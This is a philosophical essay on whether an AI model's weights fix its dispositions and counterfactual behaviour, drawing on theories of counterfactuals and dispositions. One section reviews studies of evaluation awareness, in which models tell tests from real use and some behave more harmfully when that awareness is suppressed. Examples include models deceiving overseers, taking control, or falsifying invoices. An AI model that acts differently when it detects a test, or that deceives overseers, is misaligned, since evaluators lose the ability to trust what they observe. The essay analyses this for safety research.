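# Whether an AI system's internal structure fixes its dispositions and counterfactual behaviour

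## What it means for structure to fix what a system would do

Many claims about an AI system concern what it would do rather than what it has done. A developer reports that a chatbot would refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, though no user has ever asked. A safety researcher worries that a model would deceive its overseers if it had the chance, or that an unwelcome goal would guide it in a situation nobody has tested. The system consists mostly of a long list of numbers, which anyone who has them can copy, run and alter. The numbers determine whether some of these claims are true, but the truth of others also depends on how someone chooses to describe the system. Telling the two kinds apart requires some vocabulary from philosophy and a rough idea of how the system works.

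### How a language model produces text

Most of the systems at issue are large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A program first cuts the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The model then passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, most of it multiplication by large tables of numbers. The entries in those tables are the model's weights. During training, the developer's software adjusts the weights in small steps until the model predicts text well and, in later stages, until it replies in the way the developer prefers. After training, the weights normally stay the same. The numbers that the layers compute along the way are called activations, and they differ from one input to the next.

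The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program then samples a token, meaning it picks one at random using those probabilities. It adds the token to the end of the text and runs the computation again on the longer text to choose the next one. A paragraph of output takes a hundred or more of these random draws.

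Chance enters only at the draw. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) uses a way of writing the process, due to Chatzi and colleagues, that makes this easy to see. For each token v in the vocabulary the program generates a separate random number, the noise, from a particular bell-like distribution. Then:

next token = the v for which score(v) + noise(v) is largest

If the noise is drawn from the right distribution, each token is chosen with exactly its assigned probability. The text, the weights and the noise together determine the next token. If the noise is not specified, the text and weights still determine the probability of every token.

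Users seldom interact with the bare model. The developer usually places a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, ahead of the user's words. It may also connect the model to tools such as web search, whose results are added to the model's input, and run filters, separate programs that block some requests or replies. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers are adopting "defence-in-depth", combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage. These additions make "it would refuse" ambiguous, because the weights themselves may produce a refusal, or they may produce the requested answer and a filter may block it. Two companies could therefore run the same weights and give their users different results.

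### Dispositions and what underlies them

A glass in a cupboard is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Fragility is the stock example of a disposition, a property of responding in a certain way under certain conditions, which a thing can have without ever showing it. Philosophers call the conditions the stimulus (here, a blow) and the response the manifestation (shattering). The disposition is associated with a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if something were the case that is not. For the glass, the counterfactual is that it would shatter if someone struck it. On the simplest theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), the glass has the disposition exactly when the counterfactual is true. A fragile glass in thick packing is a problem for this theory, because it would survive the blow.

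The glass would break because of its microscopic structure, which is the causal basis of its fragility. In 1982, Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson gave the best-known definition of a causal basis as the property that, together with the stimulus, is causally sufficient for the manifestation or, where the disposition works by chance, for the relevant chance of the manifestation. Some philosophers hold that every causal basis must be a categorical property, meaning one that consists in more than what its bearer would do. Shape is the usual example. There is no generally accepted test for which properties are categorical, but some cases are clear enough to work with.

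Suppose a model would refuse a request for a nerve-agent recipe, in one exact wording that no one has ever sent. The stimulus is the arrival of that text, and the manifestation is a refusal. The causal basis is the weights, or whichever part of them produces the refusal, in the architecture (the plan of layers) to which they belong. The clause about chance applies because the model's replies are sampled, so the weights and the request may fix only a 98% chance of refusal, with compliance in the remaining draws. One can write out the weights in full without mentioning any request or reply, and in roughly this respect they resemble the shape of a glass rather than its fragility.

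### Supervenience, grounding and interpreter-relativity

The claim that a model's structure fixes its dispositions may mean only that the dispositions supervene on the structure. One set of properties, A, supervenes on another, B, when two things cannot differ in A without differing in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule. Her copy must have the same arrangement of colours as the original, so the arrangement of colours supervenes on the molecules. Authorship and price do not, because the copy has a different painter and a different price.

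If an engineer copies a model's weights to a second computer, the two copies assign the same probability to each next token after any given text (apart from small rounding differences between kinds of chip), but they can differ in their owner, system prompt and filters. So anyone claiming supervenience has to specify what the property supervenes on. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the shapes on a dollar bill supervene on the arrangement of the ink, but its being a dollar supervenes only on a wider set of facts that includes who printed it. Similarly, whether a chatbot would refuse a user supervenes on the weights together with the prompt, tools and filters, not on the weights alone.

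The word "can" in the definition also has stronger and weaker senses. Two metals cannot differ in electrical conductivity without differing in thermal conductivity, but only because a law of nature links the two. For a network considered as a mathematical function, the impossibility is mathematical, but for a machine in a data centre it also depends on the chips working as their makers intended.

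Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept supervenience for neural networks. They describe a network as a deterministic function whose weights researchers know and whose output they can compute for any given input, and they suggest that its properties supervene on these low-level mathematical facts. They also stress that researchers who know every weight cannot readily work out what the network is doing. This is to be expected, because supervenience is only a claim about how properties vary with the low-level facts and does not explain why they vary that way.

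A is grounded in B when A holds because B does, which is more than A and B varying together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) gives the example of a bowl that is brittle in virtue of the ionic bonds between its atoms. The bowl's brittleness consists in these bonds. They do not cause it in the ordinary sense, in which an earlier event brings about a later one.

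Supervenience can hold without grounding. Suppose that a model refuses a certain request with probability 0.98 and fails to refuse it with probability 0.02. Two models cannot differ in one of these probabilities without differing in the other, so each supervenes on the other. But the model does not have either probability because it has the other. It has both because of its weights. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the same point with the area and radius of a circle, and adds a stranger example: the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether Sara is wearing a black T-shirt, because the sum cannot vary. So showing that a model's dispositions covary with its weights does not show that it has them because of its weights. Hardly anyone would doubt that a model's weights explain its refusals, since one can trace the computation. It is less obvious that they explain why "the model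 is honest" or "the model wants to stay switched on".

A claim is interpreter-relative when its truth depends on a choice of description, mapping or standard that the system's structure does not settle. For example, the model might reply to the nerve-agent request with a page on the history of chemical weapons, name two ingredients, and urge the reader to leave them alone. One evaluator might mark this as a refusal and another, using a stricter scheme, as partial compliance, and the model's weights do not determine which scheme is right.

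Refusal still supervenes on the weights under either the lenient or the strict scheme, because each scheme gives identical models identical marks. Supervenience fails only if the scheme may change between one model and its copy. Evidence that a label covaries with structure is therefore no evidence that the label is free of an interpreter's choices. Grounding allows a finer distinction, because philosophers separate full from partial grounds. Truck drivers are on strike partly in virtue of picketing, but a full account must add facts about their employer. Similarly, the weights and the request may partly ground the verdict "refusal", with the marking scheme needed to complete the account. Some schemes may still be better than others because they group replies that really are alike.

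### Three kinds of fact

The simplest facts about what a model would do concern its output on an exact input. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) defines a counterfactual output as one that the model might have generated given a different prompt. The definition uses "might" because outputs are sampled, and how to treat that randomness is a question for theories of counterfactuals. The case for structure is still about as strong here as it could be, because the weights, the architecture and the exact sequence of tokens together determine the output probabilities, which anyone with the weights and a large enough computer can calculate.

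A disposition described as "honest" is different because the description specifies no exact input. To judge from a model's outputs whether it is honest, someone must first decide which inputs call for honesty, which replies count as honest, and how many lapses an honest model may have. Suppose a user asks a model to play a believer in a flat Earth, then asks whether the Earth is round, and the model answers no. The output is certain, but it is unclear whether it was a lie. Ordinary dispositions are similarly vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the word "fragile" leaves it unclear whether twisting counts as part of the stimulus, or splintering as part of the manifestation.

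Structure might also fix the algorithm or attitude behind the output. A model might give true answers because it tracks the truth or because it tracks what its evaluators want to hear, and the two processes could agree on every question evaluators have asked. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw the corresponding distinction for explanations of a network. An explanation has "behavioural faithfulness" if it yields the same outputs as the network, and "explanatory faithfulness" only if its steps also match the network's internal steps.

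If a model's structure fixes its exact outputs, it does not follow that the structure also fixes whether the model is honest or which procedure it uses. A complete table of the model's outputs for every possible input would not classify any of them as honest without a further rule for doing so. Many different procedures can also produce the same table, so we cannot tell from the table which one the model uses. Nor does structure's failure to fix one of these things show that it fails to fix another. The weights fix the activations as well as the outputs, and the activations may single out one procedure even if "honest" is too vague for structure to settle whether it applies.

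### The hierarchical equality task

A toy problem helps to keep these questions apart. In the hierarchical equality task the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or both are mismatched, and "false" if one pair matches and the other does not. In symbols, for objects w, x, y and z, the answer is the truth value of

(w = x) = (y = z)

So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, trace this version to the psychologist David Premack in 1983. Researchers have since used such tasks to test for abstract thought in infants and animals, because a correct answer requires recognising a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees have succeeded, but pigeons have not.

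A neural network receives the objects as lists of numbers. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), each list has four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and two objects are equal only if all four numbers match. The network outputs a probability for each of the two answers. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020), an earlier study of the task, takes the answer with the higher probability as the network's prediction, without sampling.

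Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a small network that answered every training and test example correctly, including examples made of objects absent from its training. This doesn't settle whether the network has the disposition to judge that two pairs stand in the same relation, which is not quite a question about outputs. In exact arithmetic, such a network computes a continuous function, so a tiny enough change in the input makes only a tiny change in the probabilities. Suppose the network confidently and correctly labels two matching pairs "true", and we then shift one number in one object very slightly. That pair no longer matches, so the right answer is now "false", but the probabilities have barely changed and the network still answers "true". Every network of this kind that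 gets the matching pairs right must therefore fail on some near misses, which almost never turn up among randomly chosen test examples. One person may describe the network as judging equality with rare errors, and another as judging near-equality with none, and they can still agree about every output.

Identifying the algorithm a network uses is a separate difficulty. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), one reason for choosing the task was that it has an obvious solution in steps: check whether the first pair matches, check whether the second pair matches, then check whether the two results agree. In their 2023 experiments, Geiger and colleagues also considered two other algorithms. One works out only whether the first pair matches and leaves everything else to the final step. The other registers only which object came first and does all the comparing at the end. All three algorithms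 give the same answer on every possible input, so even a complete list of the network's answers could not show which one it uses. To find out, researchers have to intervene on the activations and compare the effects with those of matching changes to each algorithm. The theory behind this method is called causal abstraction.

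## Counterfactuals about inputs

The counterfactual "If the prompt had been x', the model would have said y" is simple to state, but its truth depends on what we assume stayed the same when the prompt changed. The sentence leaves this unspecified, and philosophers have argued since the 1940s about how to decide it.

### Which facts to hold fixed

Nelson Goodman raised the problem in 1947 with a match that nobody strikes. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true, but only because we assume that the room had oxygen, the match was dry and there was little wind. We can't assume that every other actual fact would have stayed the same, because one of those facts is that the match did not light. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), Goodman thought that "if A, then C" is true when A, together with facts "cotenable" with A, entails C. Goodman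 saw that defining cotenable facts as those that would still have held if A had been true is circular, since it explains one counterfactual by means of others.

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot about mortgage rates, and we say that the chatbot would have refused if the prompt had been a request for a nerve-agent recipe. We hold its weights fixed, but not its actual reply, which was about mortgages. It is less clear whether we also hold fixed the bank's system prompt and the filter that blocks dangerous replies. Someone assessing the bank's product would keep both, but someone deciding whether to publish the weights would drop both, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter.

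In 1960, W. V. Quine illustrated this kind of shift by asking whether Caesar, if he had been in charge during the Korean War, would have used the atom bomb or catapults. The bomb sounds right when the conversation is about Caesar's brutality, and catapults sound right when it is about the weapons he knew. Similarly, one person may say that the chatbot would have refused and another that it would have complied, and each may be right about the case they have in mind.

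An exact prompt removes part of this uncertainty. If x' is the whole sequence of tokens that the network receives, including the system prompt and the earlier conversation, there is nothing about the input left to infer from context. Exact prompts also remove another of Goodman's puzzles, which is that adding information to the "if" clause of a counterfactual can change whether it is true: the match would have lit if I had struck it, but not if I had struck it in a room without oxygen. Likewise, a chatbot might refuse a request but comply when the same request is inside a long story. If we describe the prompt only as "a request for the recipe", we need a theory of why the first claim is still true given the second. We don't need one if we specify exact prompts, because the request alone and the request inside a story are different inputs, each with its own output probabilities.

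### Closest worlds

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis replaced Goodman's further premises with a comparison between possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. On Stalnaker's theory, from 1968, we look at the single closest world to ours in which A is true, and "if A, then C" is true if C is true there. Lewis allowed several worlds to be equally close. On his theory, from 1973, the counterfactual is true when some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but without C. (It is also true, trivially, if there is no world with A to consider.)

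Lewis at first took closeness to be overall similarity in the everyday sense. Kit Fine objected in 1975 with a counterexample. If President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world in ruins, so Lewis's theory seems to give the wrong answer. The same problem would arise for "if the AI agent had sent the delete command, the company would have lost its database", since a world in which a network fault blocks the command is more like ours than one in which the database is lost.

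Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the criteria for similarity between worlds. The most important is avoiding large violations of the laws of nature, followed by matching our world perfectly over as much of space and time as possible, and then avoiding even small violations. Approximate similarity in particular facts counts for little or nothing. The short circuit requires an extra small violation and achieves only approximate similarity, so the world with the war is closer.

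For a prompt x' that nobody sent, the closest worlds on this ranking match ours until shortly before x' arrives. Then a small departure puts x' into the network's input, and the computer runs as usual. The weights are the same in those worlds because training ended long before the departure. So Lewis's theory supports engineers' usual practice of loading the same weights and typing in x'.

The two theories have different implications when the program samples its output. Suppose that on x' the model refuses in 98% of draws, and that nothing settles which draw it would have made. The model then refuses in some of the closest worlds and gives the recipe in others. According to Lewis, "it would have refused" and "it would have complied" are both false. Stalnaker holds that one of them is true, though it may be indeterminate which.

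### Intervening on the prompt

Critics such as Alan Hájek object that science has no use for Lewis's notion of similarity. Judea Pearl's approach, which is common in computer science, doesn't use it. We start from a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. To evaluate "if A, then C", we intervene on the model by deleting the equations for the variables in A, setting those variables so that A is true, and recomputing everything that depends on them. The counterfactual is true if C is true in the recomputed model.

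For a reply of a single token, the equations might be:

scores := f(weights, prompt)

reply := g(scores, sampling settings, noise)

The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side determines the left, not the reverse. To find what the model would have said, we set the prompt to x', keep the weights, settings and noise fixed, and recompute the scores and then the reply. We ignore why anyone would have sent x'. A customer who asked for a nerve-agent recipe would probably have written a different first message too, but the intervention removes the customer's influence on the prompt, so the earlier conversation stays the same unless x' includes a new one.

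Pearl's theory also faces a version of Goodman's circle, since some philosophers doubt that we can understand the equations without already understanding counterfactuals. This is less of a problem for a language model than for most systems, because programmers have written its equations down and we can evaluate them as arithmetic. We still have to choose the variables. If we treat the system prompt as a separate variable, we hold it fixed when the user's message changes, but if we treat all the text as one variable, we have to specify the whole text.

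### From probabilities to a particular reply

When a counterfactual's consequent states a chance, as in "if the prompt had been x', the model would have had a 98% chance of refusing", the weights, the architecture and the exact prompt settle whether it is true, leaving rounding aside for now. Some philosophers of science analyse counterfactuals in general this way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, "if A had been true, C would have had chance p" is true if the chance of C given A was p shortly before it was settled that A was false.

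People usually leave out the number and say that the model would refuse. Hannes Leitgeb would count this as true if the chance of refusal is high enough. Hájek requires a chance of 1, so for him it is false, as are most counterfactuals that people assert. Leitgeb's view fits ordinary speech better, but it allows each of many counterfactuals to be true when the claim that they all hold together is false. Suppose a hundred people were to send x', each with an independent 98% chance of a refusal. If 95% is high enough, it is true of each person that the model would refuse them, but the chance that it would refuse all of them is 0.98^100, or about 13%. A developer who says that a model "would refuse this request" may therefore be right about any one conversation, even if the model is likely to comply at least once in a month of them.

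We can instead ask which reply the system would have given to a different prompt. This depends on the sampling settings, above all the temperature, a number by which the program divides the scores before turning them into probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and at temperature zero the program takes the token with the highest score. Above zero, the reply also depends on noise, so we have to decide whether to hold fixed the noise the program actually used. In Sidney Morgenbesser's coin-toss example, you decline to bet on heads, the coin lands heads, and a friend says you would have won if you had bet. The friend holds the result of the toss fixed, and most people agree with him, although Lewis's ranking gives particular facts like this little weight. Lewis admitted that he didn't know what to make of such cases. On Pearl's theory the friend is right if the bet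 doesn't affect the toss. Similarly, the prompt usually doesn't affect the noise in a sampling program, because the program computes the noise from a starting number, the seed, which can be set before any prompt arrives.

Fixing the seed is not quite enough to determine what the model would have said on x'. We also have to hold the sampling code fixed. Suppose the next token must be either "Sorry" or "Sure", and "Sorry" has a probability of 0.6 on the actual prompt and 0.4 on x'. The program draws a number between 0 and 1, then goes down its list of tokens, adding up their probabilities, and stops at the token where the total passes the number. Let the number be 0.3. If "Sorry" always comes first in the list, the program picks "Sorry" on both prompts. If the list starts with the more probable token, the program picks "Sorry" on the actual prompt but "Sure" on x'. The two programs sample from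 the same probabilities with the same seed, but they produce different outputs on x'.

Even at temperature zero, where sampling adds no noise, a model can give different replies to the same prompt. Horace He tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, and let each reply run to 1,000 tokens. He got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

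The cause is rounding. A computer stores each number to a limited precision, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. It gives 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). A server usually processes requests from many users together in batches, and the batch size can affect how the software splits up long sums. The resulting change in the order of addition shifts the scores very slightly, which can change which token scores highest when two are almost tied. The rest of the reply may then be different. If the server received the same set of requests again, it would give the same replies, but users don't know what other requests it is handling. He also ran the test with modified software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a smaller test, the improved version of this software took 42 seconds for a job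 that normally takes 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), about a widely used program for running models, reports an average slowdown of about 34%. The program also lets users set a seed for each request, which makes replies repeatable above temperature zero as well.

The prompt, the weights and a temperature of zero did not determine the reply, and a full specification would have had to include the other traffic on the server. Each distinct 1,000-token reply appeared in fewer than 8% of runs, so none of them can be called what the model would have written. But all the replies began with the same 102 tokens, and they all placed Feynman's birth in the same city, since Queens is part of New York City. A counterfactual about a reply's general content can therefore be true even when the corresponding one about its exact words is false.

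### A causal claim or a mathematical one

The claim that a different prompt would have led to a different output seems to be about cause and effect. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021) took this view of a network that reads mammograms, describing the passage of an image through its layers as a causal process. Buijsman disagrees in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* (2026), arguing that a machine-learning system is an abstract object because researchers define and analyse it as a mathematical function, and because software in general is a specification that many different machines can carry out. On his account, there are causes in the chips that run the software but, strictly speaking, none in the system itself.

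This raises a difficulty about counterfactuals, because mathematical truths could not have been otherwise. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley extend the closest-worlds theory to impossible worlds to handle cases such as "if 2 + 2 had been 5", and Buijsman uses their account. That extension hardly seems necessary for counterfactuals about inputs. The claim that the output on x' would have been y just means that f(x') = y, which is a truth about the actual function whatever input it received. Buijsman himself says that the counterfactual output is just what the actual system produces when given a different input.

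Buijsman spends more time on a second difficulty, which is that causes explain their effects and not the other way round, but an equation can be read in either direction. Some programs take a rejected loan application and calculate the smallest change that would have led the network to approve it, so we can reason from a different output back to a different input. Buijsman argues that the order of execution supplies the missing direction. Any machine that runs the software has to use the input before it reaches the output, and if we altered the output directly, the input would stay the same. Pearl writes this asymmetry as ":=".

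Buijsman also says that, barring bugs or malfunctions, a machine running the system will give the same answers as the abstract system. The Feynman experiment casts some doubt on this, because the server was working as its designers intended and still gave 80 different answers to one question. Calling rounding a malfunction would imply that nearly every commercial AI service malfunctions all the time. It seems better to say that the function the server computes takes batch size as a further input. There are then at least two functions, the ideal one that the weights and architecture define on exact numbers and the one that a particular installation computes. A power cut could falsify a causal claim about what a particular server would have sent a customer on a given day, but not a mathematical claim about either function.

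### Situations and the texts that realise them

Safety researchers are seldom interested in one exact string of tokens. They want to know whether a model would take control of its developer's computers if it really could, and "it really could" describes a situation, not an input. Very many texts could reach a model in that situation. If we knew how likely each of them was, we could calculate:

chance of the conduct in the situation = the sum, over all texts x, of (chance that x would arrive in the situation) × (chance of the conduct on x)

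The weights and the exact input fix the second factor, given a sampling method and a rule for what counts as the conduct. They don't fix the first, which depends on the tools, users and computers around the model. The first factor also depends on the model's own output, because in a long task most of the input may be text the model wrote earlier.

The description "if it really could take control" is also ambiguous. A model might have an administrator password that works, with nothing in its input showing that it works. In one sense the model could then take control, but its input is the same as it would be if the password were useless, so its next-token probabilities are the same too. Most people who worry about this counterfactual presumably mean a case where the model has evidence of its opportunity. We then have to decide how much evidence it has and in what form.

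For the same reason, a model cannot behave differently in a test and in real use if the two inputs match token for token. In practice the inputs differ, and models can often tell which come from tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about whether each transcript came from a test, and scored the transcript by the share of "evaluation" answers. They then calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random transcript from real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models from each of three companies did better than older ones.

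These figures may partly reflect the mix of transcripts, since the evaluations leaned towards short questions and answers and the real use towards coding sessions. The study also found that which model wrote a real-use transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. All six models in that part of the study rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. So how realistic a situation looks depends partly on which model is in it.

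Li and colleagues measured whether a model can tell that it is being tested when someone asks, but not whether it considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. They studied six open-weight models and found a direction in each one's activations that separates prompts addressed by "an AI evaluator" from prompts addressed by "a real user". At the best layer, this direction also distinguished benchmark questions from real conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. The models rarely mentioned being tested, and a judge model found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. But when the researchers pushed the activations of four of the models towards the evaluation side, the judge's scores rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale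 from 0 to 3. These scores measure only what the models say about being tested, so the result does not show an effect on whether they misbehave.

There is also evidence, though patchier, that models behave differently when they detect a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed the signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in some cases became more likely to take harmful actions in scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which Schoen and colleagues changed how often a model acted covertly by adding or removing remarks about being tested in the reasoning it writes before answering. This changed the model's input, because the model computes its next tokens from that reasoning. However, *Evaluation Awareness Is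 Not One Capability* (2026) finds only a weak connection between detecting a test and behaving differently in it, though it studies behaviour in detail in only one model. The effect seems real in some models, but nobody has shown that it is large in most.

Evaluators can't avoid the problem by telling the model that the situation is real. A prompt that describes a real opportunity still differs from the text that a real opportunity would produce. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose system prompt stated that they were in deployment still indicated that they were in an evaluation between 15% and 55% of the time.

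### Whether the answers lie in the world

Counterfactuals may depend less on the mind of the person asking than all this suggests. *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?*, by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth 2019), defends this more moderate view with an example from electronics. If a 1,000-ohm resistor is connected to a supply that maintains 1 volt, a current of 1 milliamp flows. If the same resistor is connected to a supply that maintains 1 milliamp, the voltage across it is 1 volt. The measurements are identical, but an engineer would say that the voltage causes the current in the first circuit and that the current causes the voltage in the second. Replacing the resistor with one of 2,000 ohms would reduce the current in the first circuit to half a milliamp, but raise the voltage in the second to 2 volts.

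Wentworth concludes that the world determines the answers to such questions, since anyone can swap the resistor and look, but that the choice of which questions to ask is mainly ours. That choice isn't arbitrary, because some groups of questions need far less information than others. A few numbers about each component are enough to answer every question about voltages and currents, but not to find the circuit's weight or the remainder when the number of protons in a wire is divided by three.

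In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that unless we actually swap the resistor, "we can swap it" is just another counterfactual. Wentworth agreed that counterfactuals ultimately belong to our map of the world, but added that a map has to match the world to be useful, which leaves much less freedom than one might think. His earlier post *Cartographic Processes* explains that a map matches the world when the answers we get from it to some class of questions reliably predict the answers we would get from the world.

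Wentworth conceded more than he needed to about exact inputs to a language model. The ideal function has a value at x' whether or not anyone computes it, so the claim that f(x') = y does not depend on what we could do. The earlier choices, such as whether to keep the noise or the bank's filter, determine which question we are asking, and once we have chosen a question, it has a definite answer. Wentworth also remarks that the resistor alone doesn't settle the answer, because the power supply matters too. The same is true of a language model, where the weights are like the resistor, and the sampling code and the server are like part of the power supply.

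His division works less well for "if it could really take control, it would". A question about a situation has a definite answer only when someone has specified which texts count as the situation and how likely each one is, and no one has done this for a takeover. Two evaluators could have the same weights and a perfect record of the model's output on every text, and still arrive at different probabilities because they disagree about what a model would see on the way to taking control. Running the model again would not resolve their disagreement, which would be partly about the world outside the model and partly about what they meant by the question.

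## Dispositions and the conditionals that test them

To decide whether a model is disposed to deceive, we need a rule connecting that disposition to particular counterfactuals. The simplest rule, which Gilbert Ryle, Goodman and Quine all endorsed, uses only one:

x is disposed to M in C if and only if x would M if C.

According to the simple conditional analysis, a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. Here, being struck is the stimulus and breaking is the manifestation. The analysis doesn't apply directly to words like "fragile" and "honest", which name neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Lewis therefore first replaced such a word with a phrase that names both, then analysed the phrase. For "honest", the phrase might be "disposed to admit a mistake when a user asks about it", though other choices would also be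 reasonable. Even with an agreed phrase, the analysis has problems.

### Finks, masks and mimics

Suppose a wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. In 1994 C. B. Martin imagined connecting a dead wire to a device, the electro-fink, that senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just before they touch. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, so the simple analysis counts it as live even though it is dead. The device can also run in reverse, making a live wire dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it, so that the analysis counts the live wire as dead.

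An AI company could build the reversed device. Suppose a bookkeeping model is disposed to falsify an invoice when its user asks, but a monitor reads each request first and, if the request is fraudulent, halts the model and clears its weights from the server's memory. The server would not produce a false invoice if a user asked for one, even though the model it was running until the request arrived was disposed to produce one. A service could work like Martin's original device if it ran a general model and, when a medical question came in, replaced the model's weights with others trained on medicine. The service would then give a specialist's answer, which the general model has no disposition to give.

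Packing protects a fragile glass in a different way, by stopping the blow from breaking it without changing the glass's structure. Mark Johnston called this kind of interference a mask. An output filter can mask a model's disposition by deleting the false invoice after the model writes it and before the user sees it. A monitor that only interrupts the model halfway through the invoice is also a mask, because the weights are still in memory.

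In Lewis's example of a mimic, a person who hates styrofoam hears the distinctive sound a styrofoam dish makes when struck, and comes and tears it apart. The dish would break if struck, but it is not disposed to break when struck. Similarly, a model might admit its mistakes to evaluators only because it recognises their questions as a test. It would admit a mistake if an evaluator asked, so on the simple analysis it is disposed to admit mistakes when asked. But whatever recognises the test is in the model's own weights, whereas the hater of styrofoam is outside the dish. It seems better to say that the model does have a disposition, to admit mistakes when it detects a test, and that the evaluators have described it too broadly.

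Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen think the simple analysis can handle these cases. On their view, the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, and it would break if struck without packing, but it is not disposed to break when struck. Similarly, a company's product may be disposed to supply false invoices when asked with the filter off, but not disposed to supply them when asked.

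If we add "without interference" to exclude every possible interference, and the phrase just means "unless something stops it", the claim becomes trivial, because anything would break when struck unless something stopped it from breaking. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman add that an object can have an Achilles' heel. A concrete block may be sturdy even though one freak blow to one corner would shatter it. If it is about to receive that blow, it would break if struck, even though nothing has interfered. Similarly, a model may refuse a request in almost every wording but comply when one strange string of characters follows it. If the next person to ask will add that string, the simple analysis counts the model as disposed to comply when asked.

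### Lewis's repair

In 1997 Lewis proposed holding fixed whatever underlies the disposition. In slightly simplified form:

x is disposed to M in C if and only if x has an intrinsic property B such that, if C happened and x kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause x to M.

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. For a model, the intrinsic property B could be its weights. If the bookkeeping model received the fraudulent request and kept its weights, the request and the weights would together produce a false invoice, so the model is disposed to write one. The general model would not give a specialist's answer if it kept its own weights, so it is not disposed to give one. Both conclusions seem right, and an engineer can check them by copying each model's weights to a server that has no monitor and no replacement weights.

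Masks and mimics are harder for Lewis because they leave B in place. The filter deletes the invoice however long the model keeps its weights. For masks, Lewis specified the stimulus more narrowly, so that the glass is disposed to break when struck without packing. For mimics, he required the manifestation to come about by a direct and standard process. The dish would break only because the hater of styrofoam stepped in, which isn't the standard way for fragile things to break.

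To apply this to the model that admits its mistakes only in tests, we need a standard process for admitting a mistake. Perhaps that process goes from the model's record of what it did to its answer, regardless of who seems to be asking. Good answers in tests cannot establish whether a given model produces its answers this way, because that depends on its internal computation.

Lewis also believed that all dispositions are intrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this fits badly with his answer about masks. If the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, but an exact duplicate without packing is, then the disposition depends on the packing. The same problem arises for a set of weights with and without a filter, unless we distinguish the weights' disposition from that of the whole product.

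Sometimes what interferes with a disposition is intrinsic to the object. Choi imagines an object with the microstructure of a fragile glass and another intrinsic property that would destroy this microstructure if anyone struck the object. He denies that the object is fragile, but several other philosophers disagree. Safety training may produce something similar. A model's weights could contain everything needed to write a nerve-agent recipe, along with whatever training added to make it refuse, so there would be no separate filter to remove. On Choi's view, the model would lack the disposition to give the recipe, while on his opponents' view it could have the disposition but mask it. The two sides would agree about every output and could also agree about every activation.

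### Counting cases

Manley and Wasserman's own proposal, from 2008, doesn't rely on a single counterfactual:

x is disposed to M in C if and only if x would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases.

A C-case is a scenario specific enough to settle everything causally relevant to whether x will M. The suitable proportion depends on the stimulus and on the context in which someone ascribes the disposition. The packed glass is disposed to break when struck because it would break in enough of the possible strikings, many of which involve no packing. The concrete block isn't, because it would stay intact in nearly all of its possible strikings. The proposal also accounts for comparisons such as "more fragile than", which a single counterfactual cannot do because it is either true or false.

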